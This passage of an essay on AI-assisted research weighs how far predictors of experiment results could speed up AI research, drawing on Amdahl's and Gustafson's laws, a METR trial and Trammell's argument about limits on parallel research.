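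If experiments and other research work had the same elasticity, a predictor that removed a build-and-run share of 50% would have a ceiling of at least 4, not 2. But lines of code are a poor measure of research. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI tools wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa also describes colleagues generating barely useful code, such as a tool that diagrams all of a project's dependencies. The eightfold increase is good evidence that people do much more of an activity once it takes little effort, but weaker evidence that the additional work is valuable. If predictions took no effort, researchers would surely ask many more questions, but some of those questions would be barely useful.

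Computer scientists had a similar dispute about Amdahl's law. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported on three physics and engineering programs at Sandia National Laboratories, in which the sequential part took 0.4–0.8% of the time on one processor. Amdahl's law limits such programs to speedups of about 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors. Gustafson's group measured 1,016 to 1,021. They got there by making the problems larger, for example by simulating an object in finer detail. Users with a faster computer, he argued, tend to keep the running time the same and do more with it. If $s$ is the share of time that the sequential part takes on the new machine with $N$ processors, the scaled speedup is

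$$s + (1-s)N.$$

Suppose a predictor answers experimental questions ten times as fast, and a team still spends half its time getting answers. The scaled speedup is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5.5$, compared with 1.82 under Amdahl's law.

However, the sequential part of Gustafson's programs barely grew with the size of the problem. Making a grid finer takes no new ideas, but in research somebody has to think of each additional experiment and work out what its result means. Suppose each question takes an hour of thought and an hour to test. A researcher gets through 50 questions in 100 hours. If prediction cuts the hour of testing to six minutes, the researcher gets through 91, or 1.82 times as many. So Amdahl's figure applies again when each additional question needs more thought.

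Forecasts that take little compute could also replace some of a researcher's thinking. Instead of reasoning carefully about which of twenty designs is best, a researcher might ask the predictor about all twenty. If this halved the thinking time as well, each question would take 36 minutes and the researcher would get through 3.3 times as many as before. Replacing thought with forecasts seems promising for choosing training settings and much less so for deciding what should count as deception.

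### Working in parallel

Teams could try to avoid the shortage of ideas by adding people or AI agents, but then they have to divide the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams doing the same research are worth little more than one. He argues that there is a limit to how much research effort can be productive at once, and that the usual growth models leave this limit out. Better ways of dividing, coordinating and recombining the work would raise the limit.

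Part of the limit comes from experiments that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers can do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. But he suggests that a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes in parallel. A predictor of experiment results could do the same for AI researchers.

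If ten experiments take 14 hours each and every result determines what to try next, running them in order takes 140 hours of machine time. A team with a predictor could forecast the first nine results, plan all ten experiments in advance and run them at the same time, finishing in 14 hours. This works only if all nine forecasts are right. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is 63%. At 77%, the best accuracy on pairs of published ideas, it is about 10%. If a forecast is wrong, the experiments up to that point are still the right ones, but the team has to replan the rest. The team also needs enough processors to run ten experiments at once, so this use of a predictor saves time but no compute.

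Prediction helps less with coordination, the other part of the limit. Researchers still have to avoid duplicating each other's work and combine what they find. A commenter on the slow-corporation essay worried that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. Trammell notes that copies of one AI model have similar biases, which is a severe limitation today. A shared predictor could also make human teams more alike, because teams that trust the same forecasts will drop the same ideas and miss the same surprises.
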